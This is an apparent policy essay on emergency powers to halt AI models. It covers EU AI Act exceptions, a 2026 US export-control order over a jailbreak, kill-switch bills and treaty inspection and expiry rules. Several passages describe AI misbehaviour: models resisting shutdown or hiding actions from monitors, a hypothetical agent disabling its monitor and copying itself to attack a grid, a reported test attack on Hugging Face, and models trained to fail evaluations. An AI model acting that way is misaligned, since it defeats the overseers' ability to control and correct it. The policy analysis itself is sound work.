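The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and its exceptions mostly benefit governments. The broadest excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires no crisis and never expires, so it isn't really an emergency clause. The usual justification is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies.

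The second exception concerns conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before anyone sells it or puts it into service. For exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, a national regulator can let a system into use while the assessment is still under way. In urgent cases, the police or civil protection services can start using a system and request approval afterwards. The exception relaxes only the procedure, because the regulator may approve a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements.

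The third concerns live facial recognition and similar systems that identify people at a distance in public places. The Act bans the police from using them except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. National law must also permit the use. Normally a court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, but in urgent cases the police may begin without approval.

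| Exception | Who decides first | Time limit | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military, defence and national security | The government that uses the system | None | Nobody under the Act itself |
| Use before conformity assessment is complete | A national regulator, or in urgent cases the police or civil protection services | A "limited period" with no maximum; urgent users must request approval "without undue delay" | The regulator, by refusing; the European Commission, if it or another member state objects within 15 days |
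| Urgent live biometric identification | The police | They must request approval within 24 hours | A court or independent authority, by refusing |

If the regulator or court refuses an urgent request, the police must stop at once and discard the results. This rule is better than those in many constitutions, because the refusal itself ends the power. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to the request, and the Act sets no deadline for the decision. If a court takes five days, the police could keep scanning a crowd for almost six days without approval, unless national law is stricter. Deleting the data afterwards will not help a protester whom officers have already recognized. Similarly, if nobody objects to a regulator's approval within 15 days, the Act treats it as justified, whereas South Korea's failed amendment would have treated silence as a refusal.

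### Which exceptions resemble the clauses that failed

The EU AI Act's national security exclusion is the exception most like emergency powers. The government that benefits from the exclusion is also the first to decide whether it applies, and the Act does not define national security. A ministry could claim the exclusion for a system that monitors its political opponents. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. That ruling offers some protection, but people can only sue if they know about the system.

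The company exceptions share two of the same defects. The developer judges its own emergency, and the exception has no end date. A chief executive cannot arrest his board or close a newspaper, so people can still object, but their objections may have few consequences for him. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The voluntary policies are also partly separate from the legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements, while the clause on rivals is in a different document.

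The exceptions for conformity assessment and biometric identification come closest to the better constitutional designs, because someone other than the party using the exception can refuse it. How well they work will depend on how independent that person is.

So far there is little sign that anybody has abused these provisions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly lowered its safeguards on the grounds that a rival was careless. Most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so regulators have had little occasion to waive the assessment. The ban on live biometric identification has applied since February 2025. The following month Hungary let its police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Pride marches, and civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act. That dispute was about whether the ban covered the Hungarian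 system, not about the urgent procedure. The lack of known abuse is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a company could take its rivals into account in an ordinary risk assessment, and a security service could use an excluded system in secret, without either leaving a public trace.

The company clauses would be easy to improve. An adjustment could lapse after 90 days unless an outside auditor, with access to both companies' safeguards, confirmed that the rival's were still weaker. The rival might refuse the audit, so the rule would probably have to come from a law or an industry agreement.

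## Proposed government powers to halt AI models in an emergency

A power to halt a dangerous model imposes a restraint, unlike the exceptions in company policies. The United States has no law written for halting models. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls instead, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide for 18 days. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed more formal procedures, which differ mainly in whether an official or a judge decides first.

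### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not identify its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

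The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily. According to IAPP, a White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

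The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Outsiders could not easily judge between these accounts because, as Just Security pointed out, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

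Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered all foreign nationals. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

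It isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Users see the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, but he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued on 23 June, but the restrictions ended a week later.

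The controls ended through negotiation. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a post quoted in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic added a safeguard against the jailbreak. As a result, some routine coding requests would temporarily go to an older model, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

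Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it gave the government continuing influence over Anthropic's future models.

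### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill on audits and incident reports that includes a power to halt models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The table compares the three proposals with the June order.

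| | June 2026 order | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AEGIS draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A national security concern, not specified | A model has resisted shutdown, hidden its actions from monitors, pursued an unintended goal, or unexpectedly caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An imminent threat on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control |
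| Who orders | Commerce Department | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Review | An ordinary lawsuit | The secretary reconsiders; an appeals court can review | A departmental hearing; normally no court until there is a final order | The judge decides beforehand |
| Duration | No end date | No end date | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time, renewable without limit | Published accounts mention no time limit |
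| Limits | None stated | The action must be proportionate | Written reasons for a final order; no other federal action on the same ground | No other federal body may suspend a model |

None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible December House vote on a package including it. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns the power to halt models.

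Three other House members released an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, in November. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### What each trigger would catch

Three of the four triggers in the Kill Switch Act require no harm. A model can trigger the Act by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or by concealing an action from a monitoring system. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, has written that today's systems appear to lie or cheat occasionally. If so, a determined secretary could find a qualifying incident at almost any large developer in almost any month, much as Weimar's presidents could always find some threat to "public security and order".

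In another respect the triggers are narrow. The incident must already have occurred, so a warning is not enough, and it must have been outside "structured testing". That exclusion is awkward for the bill's supporters, who cite the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face in July, during a test. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which those models had left, but it sets no such condition for "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the whole attack was exempt. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

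The bill might not have covered the June dispute either, because most of these triggers concern a model that misbehaves on its own, while a jailbreak lets people misuse a model.

The FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft allow action before anyone is hurt, but only against a very large danger. A model likely to kill 40 people would not meet either threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers more ways a model could cause disaster, including by helping with chemical or nuclear weapons or by committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

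### One incident under two procedures

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday an AI agent working for a group of hospitals switches off the software that monitors it and continues a task it was told to stop, but nobody is hurt.

Under the Kill Switch Act, this already counts as an incident. The secretary of homeland security must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their consent. The secretary could order the developer to act by noon. The order must be proportionate, so it might only restrict one customer's access or disable one capability. If it shuts the model down, the developer has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. The secretary then has five days to answer, and the request is treated as refused if no answer comes. The model stays off throughout. The developer can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review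 the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

Under the AEGIS draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the agent imminently threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion. On these facts the judge would probably refuse, and the model would keep running unless the developer chose to stop it.

If the agent had also copied itself to outside computers and were attacking a regional power grid, Homeland Security could still act by noon. The AEGIS draft would give an independent evaluator 72 hours to report the threat after recognizing it, so Commerce might not hear of it until Thursday morning. Commerce could go to court sooner if it learned of the attack another way. Federal judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so the evaluator's deadline could cause a longer delay than the court. Neither Homeland Security's order nor the court's would stop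 the copies, because both bind only people and companies. Semafor adds that a model may hide its motives or disable the switch.

Whether a government should halt a model before investigating an alarm depends on how often alarms are false and how quickly someone corrects the false ones. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real, a real incident does $100 million of harm an hour until the model stops, and each day of shutdown costs the developer and its customers $50 million.

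- Waiting 12 hours for a judge who always decides correctly costs 0.05 × 12 × $100 million, or $60 million per alarm on average.
- Acting at once, with the secretary correcting false alarms after seven days, costs 0.95 × 7 × $50 million, or about $333 million.
- Acting at once, with a judge correcting them after one day, costs 0.95 × $50 million, or about $48 million.

These figures are invented, and a faster catastrophe would change the result. If a real incident did more than about $554 million of harm an hour, even the second option would be better than waiting. But the third option is better than the second at any level of harm, so adding a quick court hearing would improve the Kill Switch Act even if its sponsors are right that an official should act first.

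### Which orders end by themselves

An order under the Kill Switch Act lasts until the secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it. The bill doesn't require the secretary to lift the order once the danger has passed. The developer has only 60 days to challenge the order in court, so a company that tries to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, could lose its right of review while its model is still off if the talks last two months. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

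The FRONTIER Act sets the most detailed time limits. The commerce secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that a catastrophe is imminent, without hearing the developer first if there is no time. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary, or an officer he chooses, has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses within 45 days. The secretary cannot issue another on materially the same facts, which prevents the kind of restart that Trinidad and Tobago's government used. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days unless he makes new findings. He must withdraw an order when its stated conditions for withdrawal are met.

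However, the secretary renews his own orders, just as presidents renew their own national emergencies. A court can review each renewal, but only for legal errors, arbitrary decisions and abuse of discretion.

Provisional orders have a more serious gap, because no court may review one, except on constitutional claims, until the secretary issues a final order. If he lets the provisional order lapse, a judge might never examine whether the danger was real. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so they would have fitted well within the 45 days. Arroyo's eight days of martial law in Maguindanao avoided a court ruling in a similar way.

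A judge's order under the AEGIS draft might have no end date, since courts often leave an injunction in force until someone asks them to change it. But the developer could go back to ask for a change, and the secretary cannot dismiss or overrule the judge who decides. That is a better safeguard than a deadline the secretary can extend alone.

### Use against a disfavoured company

The June order is the only real case so far, and it looked bad. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right. CEPA objects that, within 24 hours of a complaint from another company, the government disabled a model it had reviewed and cleared before launch. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable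 abilities.

This evidence doesn't prove a vindictive motive. The controls ended fairly quickly, and later that month the White House also persuaded OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers, which suggests a wider policy. But the government never had to state a standard, so nobody could check whether it was treating the two companies alike.

Of the three proposals, the Kill Switch Act would be the easiest for a hostile secretary to misuse. Its triggers are broad, and every year the secretary would rewrite the definitions of the companies and systems it covers. The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress must receive a copy of the order within three days, and the secretary has to produce evidence at a hearing. The secretary could still keep a company's main product off the market for several weeks around a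 rival's launch. The AEGIS draft would be the hardest to misuse, because the secretary would have to convince a judge first.

A good procedure also has to prevent the government from using easier ways to halt a model. The Kill Switch Act leaves export controls available, so the government could send another letter like the one in June. The FRONTIER Act forbids every federal official, including the president, to restrict a model by any other means on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the government did not claim such a risk in the June letter, and an official who alleged only an ordinary security concern might still be free to use export controls. The bill would therefore restrain the government least when the alleged danger was smallest. The AEGIS draft, as described in the press, bars suspension by any other federal body on any ground.

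Even that ban might not prevent the government from pressuring companies privately. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the White House asked, and a company that agrees to a request is unlikely to sue over it.

### Too weak or too easy to abuse

Critics of the AEGIS draft think it protects the industry too much. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls it lax and notes that laboratories could pay the evaluators who judge them, though the draft forbids payment that depends on the results. Commerce would also need strong evidence within hours, and the developer would hold much of it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold because it lost two models to an order that had no threshold. Its spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and said they matched a framework the company had been promoting since June.

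The case against broader powers also rests on the events of June. Anthropic said that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Trahan complained that the administration was deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her own bill would establish a law and much of the process, but it would not involve a judge in the first 45 days.

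Part of this disagreement comes from treating every order as a shutdown. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks both a trusted way to assess risks and proportionate remedies. The Kill Switch Act lists several milder measures, such as slowing a model down, and the FRONTIER Act allows orders limited to particular users or purposes. Congress could let officials impose these milder measures on modest evidence, but make a full shutdown order lapse unless a judge confirms it within a day or two.

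The proposals do much less to address a secretary who fails to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary does not have to act. Under the AEGIS draft, only Commerce can go to the judge. Inaction could matter as much as abuse. In September, President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and a commerce secretary who agreed with him might miss a real emergency. One remedy would be to let the evaluator go directly to the judge if the secretary had not responded within a day.

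### Senator Sanders's declaration

In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency. His declaration has no legal effect, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can declare an emergency that activates special powers. Congress can create new powers to deal with AI only by passing a law.

An emergency declaration by the president would have legal effect, but it would not clearly let him switch off a model. The most likely source of authority would be the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Trump used for his tariffs. The Harvard Law Review essay describes it as an even weaker basis than export controls, partly because it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. IEEPA also deals with threats from abroad, so it would be a poor fit for an American model that had escaped its American developer.

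In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. If Congress passed it, the ban would apply without anyone declaring an emergency.

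## Triggers and automatic expiry in an international AI agreement

An order from a US cabinet secretary or federal judge would not stop a dangerous training run in another country. Several groups have therefore drafted international agreements, most of which would limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. No government has adopted one. But governments negotiating in a hurry would probably start from an existing text, so the crisis provisions in these drafts matter now.

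### What the drafts provide

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed text of an international AI agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). That is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

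A council oversees the agreement. At first it has two members, the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. If "inaction poses a security risk", the director-general, who heads a technical body, can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

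This is a real sunset with split authority, but it has several gaps:

- The director-general could use the power to raise a training limit as well as to lower it.
- Nothing forbids the director-general to make the same change again on day 31.
- Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the text does not settle whether it can do so during the first 30 days.
- The technical body can also pause a run that shows "worrisome" capabilities, but the pause has no end date. Read literally, the general veto would let the United States cancel a pause on an American run.

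The rule for challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected secret site, has a worse defect. The council must approve each one by consensus, so either founding member could veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues take the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but the default there is the opposite. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. (No state has ever requested one, so the rule is untested.)

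*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same 30-day power but a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the council cannot reach consensus on an urgent change within 24 hours, it decides by majority. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so six votes could decide the matter. Neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone, which would make the council more useful in a crisis but both governments less likely to sign.

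The two drafts also differ on whether a monitored run needs explicit approval. The website's treaty allows a run to go ahead if the agency neither answers nor asks for more time within 30 days, while the MIRI agreement requires both inspectors to sign before it can start.

Both texts contain a much stronger emergency power, called Protective Actions. A state with "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules may sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, including air strikes. Sanctions and other milder measures must normally come first, but not in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which neither text defines. The attacking state judges the evidence itself, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves anyway and that written conditions may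 prevent some misuse. Their argument is fair, and close to Machiavelli's case for having a lawful procedure. But this kind of trigger, undefined and judged by whoever uses it, failed in several constitutions.

Neither draft lets a state temporarily suspend its own obligations. A state can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its monitored chips or make them unusable, and other states may still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. These terms should discourage withdrawal, but they also give a government under severe pressure a reason to cheat secretly instead.

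Both drafts call for a review conference every three years. The MIRI council can amend its agreement by consensus. *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires every party to accept an amendment, but one that its council recommends passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty that relies on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set a computing threshold and test models above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. The recommendations do not cover what happens when two institutes disagree, how long a pause lasts or who ends it.

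*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, would require each state to prepare and regularly test a plan for halting a training run or cutting off access to a model. The later drafts would benefit from the same duty, because regular tests can reveal faults in a shutdown plan before an emergency.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree to much before a disaster. Their paper for the London think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommends that states prepare treaties in advance, in separate modules, with "red lines" that activate agreed protocols. They cite the Montreal Protocol's 2016 amendment on refrigerant gases, which governments could adopt fairly quickly because a full draft had existed for years. They also call for powers that start automatically under pre-defined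 conditions, but these are domestic, such as the power to demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system. The recommendations don't specify values for the triggers or a rule for ending the powers.

Proponents of an international AI agreement expect a crisis to help it pass because a crisis shortens deliberation and weakens vetoes. Bad emergency laws pass for the same reasons, so the missing trigger values and end dates most need to be settled beforehand.

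### What a trigger can measure

| Trigger | What people can observe | Who observes it | How someone could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | Chips, power use and running time | Data centre operators and inspectors; satellites for large sites | Split a run among small clusters, hide a site, or use more efficient methods |
| Evaluation result | Performance on tests of dangerous abilities | The developer, and institutes with deep access to the model | Withhold the most effective prompts, or train the model to fail |
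| Incident count | Reported harm and near misses | Companies, users and governments | Leave incidents unreported, divide one into several, or stage one |
| Inspectors' findings | Code, data, logs and staff interviews | Inspectors at the site | Delay access, falsify records, or bribe and threaten inspectors |

Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but a breach can be over within days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip they use as a unit. At half its top speed, a site of that size would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 56 hours. Under the MIRI agreement, the council must first agree to send challenge inspectors, and the state then has 24 hours to admit them. Enforcing a computing limit therefore depends mainly on tracking the chips before anyone starts a run.

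A fixed limit also becomes looser as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after the three years between review conferences, a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computing power at the start. They would ban much of the research behind this trend, but the urgent power to lower the limit would still be needed if some of that research continued despite the ban.

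Evaluations measure danger more directly but are less reliable, because rewording a test can greatly change the result. Scholefield and colleagues report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. But a poor score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could and the developer cooperated fully with the testers. Institutes may also get deep access only to models from their own country, which would leave each side's institute judging its own companies.

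Incidents are counted only after they happen, and a trigger based on the count penalizes countries that report honestly. If ten reported incidents started an emergency, a country with thorough reporting would set it off, while a country with as many incidents but no reporting would not. High counts and alarming test results are better used to send inspectors, whose findings can then start the emergency.

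### Two inspectors out of three

Inspectors make mistakes too, but requiring two out of a panel of three to agree can produce fewer missed breaches and fewer false alarms than relying on a single inspector. Suppose each inspector detects a real breach 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of cases without a breach, independently of the others. The panel then detects a breach with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 89.6 percent. The same calculation with 0.05 gives a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent.

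| Rule | Detects a real breach | Raises a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One inspector | 80% | 5% |
| Either of two | 96% | 9.75% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| Two of three, but one always says yes | 96% | 9.75% |
| Two of three, but one always says no | 64% | 0.25% |

When two of three inspectors must report a breach to raise the alarm, a captured inspector who always reports one lets either of the others raise it alone, while one who never does means both of the others must agree. The MIRI agreement contains both rules. Either inspector can stop a monitored run by refusing to sign, so false alarms will be common. A challenge inspection needs approval from both governments, which it has almost no chance of getting when one of them is the suspect.

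Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms if breaches are rare. In 1,000 inspections with ten real breaches, the honest panel would report about nine of the ten and raise about seven false alarms. A single inspector would report eight and raise about 50 false alarms. With one captured member who always reports a breach, the panel would raise nearly 100.

These figures depend heavily on inspectors erring independently. Suppose they all read the same power meter, and a faulty reading makes all three report a breach in 4 percent of the cases where there is none. Each inspector still has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but the panel's rate rises from 0.7 to about 4 percent. Similarly, if forged developer logs cause every missed breach, all three inspectors will miss the same ones, and the panel will detect 80 percent of breaches, the same as a single inspector.

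Inspectors should therefore work from different evidence. The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site lists evidence such as tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, mechanisms on the chips, and rerunning a declared workload elsewhere to check that the results match. A developer would find it much harder to fake all of these consistently than to fake one log.

### Two automatic rules in practice

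The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any later attempt to restore the sanctions, so the negotiators made their return the default. If a participant in the deal complained of serious non-performance, the Security Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Otherwise they came back automatically, a procedure known as snapback. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions restored could therefore veto the resolution to keep them lifted.

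Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, five short of the nine it needed, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The reversed default worked as intended, although Russia and China called the procedure invalid and refused to recognize the result.

Snapback was not fully automatic, because someone had to start it. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. The three European governments waited until seven weeks before their right to complain expired, so the deadline probably prompted their decision more than any particular breach did. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while the deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent. Restoring the sanctions did not remove the uranium or the knowledge Iranian engineers had gained by enriching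 it.

The rule also has to specify who may use it. The United States tried to start snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Council members replied that the country was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds of 2017 were designed to send money to poor countries when an outbreak met certain conditions, without a complaint or vote. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if that happened. A coronavirus outbreak had to have lasted 12 weeks and killed at least 250 people, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases had to be still increasing. The firm that checked these conditions confirmed on 17 April 2020 that COVID-19 had met them, five weeks after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. The bonds and related contracts paid about $196 million to 64 countries.

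Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had criticized the design the year before, during an Ebola outbreak. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020 without triggering the bonds, because it never killed 20 people in a second country. The bonds had conditions that nobody could dispute or manipulate, as investors wanted. The resulting trigger almost never gave a false alarm, but it missed one emergency and responded late to another. The Bank did not issue a second series.

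A 12-week wait would be much worse for AI, because in that time the site with 10,000 chips could perform 36 times as much computation as the MIRI limit allows. One solution is to let weak early evidence trigger a mild response, such as an inspection or a short pause, and require stronger evidence for anything drastic.

### What ends on the expiry date

The snapback vote shows how much the default matters when countries can't agree. Suppose the United States and China can each veto decisions about a pause order. If the order lasts until they vote to end it, a country that wants the pause can keep it in place forever, but if the order expires unless they vote to continue it, a country that dislikes the pause can end it by not agreeing to renew it.

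Automatic expiry is the better default for a measure that relaxes a limit, but it is riskier for a pause, because the dangerous training run might resume when the pause ends. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring the developer to get permission through the ordinary approval procedure before continuing after the pause expires.

The agreement also needs a cooling-off period after expiry, or the director-general could make the same change every 30 days. The parties could ban new orders based on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act would for provisional orders, or adopt Ackerman's higher threshold after a lapse. A total ban for some months would be harder to evade, but it would leave the parties without the power if a second crisis came during that time.

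None of these rules can undo what happened before the deadline. Suppose the director-general raised the training limit for 30 days so that a trusted laboratory could build a defence against a hostile AI system. Running at half its peak speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, roughly 130 times the old limit. The authority to train would lapse on day 31, but the model would still exist. Its weights might fit on one large hard drive, and anyone with a copy could keep using it. Other developers could also train their own models on its answers.

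Restraints can be just as permanent. If an emergency order makes a developer delete a model's weights and the alarm turns out to be false, the developer can recover the model only by paying to train it again from scratch. Deletion might also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. If another state bombs a data centre, the council's later review of the attack cannot undo the damage.

Emergency powers should therefore cover only reversible steps, such as pausing a run, disconnecting a model or sealing its weights in storage. Deletion can wait for the slower, ordinary procedure, although thieves might steal the sealed weights in the meantime.

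### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines these ideas with the 15-member council from the website's treaty. The numbers are only examples.

1. *Trigger.* Three inspectors, using separate evidence, watch each monitored site. The United States appoints one, China another, and the remaining parties choose the third. An emergency begins when two of them report in writing that a training run has broken a limit or that a model is acting outside its operators' control.
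2. *Powers.* The inspectors may pause the run or model and seal all copies of it. They may not order its deletion, raise a training limit or authorize force.
3. *Expiry.* The order lapses after 14 days unless nine council members vote to continue it, for no more than 30 days at a time. A simple majority can end it sooner. The state where the site is located has no vote.
4. *Return to ordinary rules.* After the order lapses, the seals stay on and the run stays stopped until the developer obtains the usual written approval.
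5. *Cooling-off.* For 60 days the inspectors may not issue another order against the same run or model unless all three accept that there is new evidence.

The easiest way to break this clause is to appoint loyal inspectors. If the run is American, the American inspector may always deny a breach and the Chinese inspector may always report one. Their votes then cancel out and the third inspector decides alone, with an 80 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate. Bribing him would be enough to control the result. A panel of five would be better, with three members from states that have no leading AI companies and a rule that three must agree. If the two national votes cancelled out again, a finding of breach would need two of the other three, which restores the original detection rate of 89.6 percent and false alarm rate of 0.7 percent.

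A government could also prevent reports by refusing inspectors access. The clause should therefore treat a refusal that lasts 24 hours as a report of a breach. This would sometimes punish an honest delay, but only with a pause.

The fourth rule partly defeats the purpose of the expiry date. If the usual approval needs both an American and a Chinese signature, as in the MIRI agreement, either government can keep a rival's run stopped indefinitely after the emergency has lapsed. Letting the council overrule a refusal would help, but then a friendly majority could restart a dangerous run. Drafters can't rule out both errors, and they should probably accept more unjustified delay, because a developer can resume a paused run, but nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model once copies have spread.

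Inspectors might also find a hidden site only after it has finished a training run, and sealing the model would then depend on finding every copy. The clause would not affect models whose weights are already public.

A state that loses the vote may turn to Protective Actions instead, which are easier to use. As long as a government can take them based on its own reading of the evidence, it has little reason to wait for inspectors. The agreement could allow force only after the panel has found a breach, or when the panel has been unable to act within two days. But Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it thinks necessary for its own security.

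Finally, a powerful state could ignore the pause and expel the inspectors. Someone at the site would have to carry out the pause unless the AI systems there were built to obey the treaty. The parties could adopt a rule like snapback, under which deliveries of chips and chipmaking equipment to that state stop automatically unless the council votes to continue them. The state's allies might reject the result, as Russia and China did over Iran. The rule would have the most effect on a state that still depended on foreign chips, and very little on one that already had enough to finish the run.

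## What changes when AI systems carry out emergency orders

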